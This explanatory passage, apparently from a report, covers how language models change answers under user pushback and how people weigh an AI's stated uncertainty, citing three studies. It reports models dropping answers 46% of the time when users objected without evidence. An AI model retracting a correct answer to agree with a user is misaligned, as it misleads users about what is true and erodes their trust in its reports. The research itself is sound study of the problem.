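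A model may also change an answer because a user objects to it, and such a change is even weaker evidence about the truth. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that training on human feedback makes models tend to agree with users. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) had models answer classification questions and then challenged the answers without offering evidence. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. But the experiment shows why users should not assume that a model has found an error whenever it retracts an answer. A reliable learner withdraws a conjecture in response to data, which an objection without evidence does not provide.

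### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Even an accurate warning protects people only if they act on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers with these warnings. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

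Without a warning, people tend to trust a model's answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only as far as the internal confidence is accurate, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer would make the user confident in it too.
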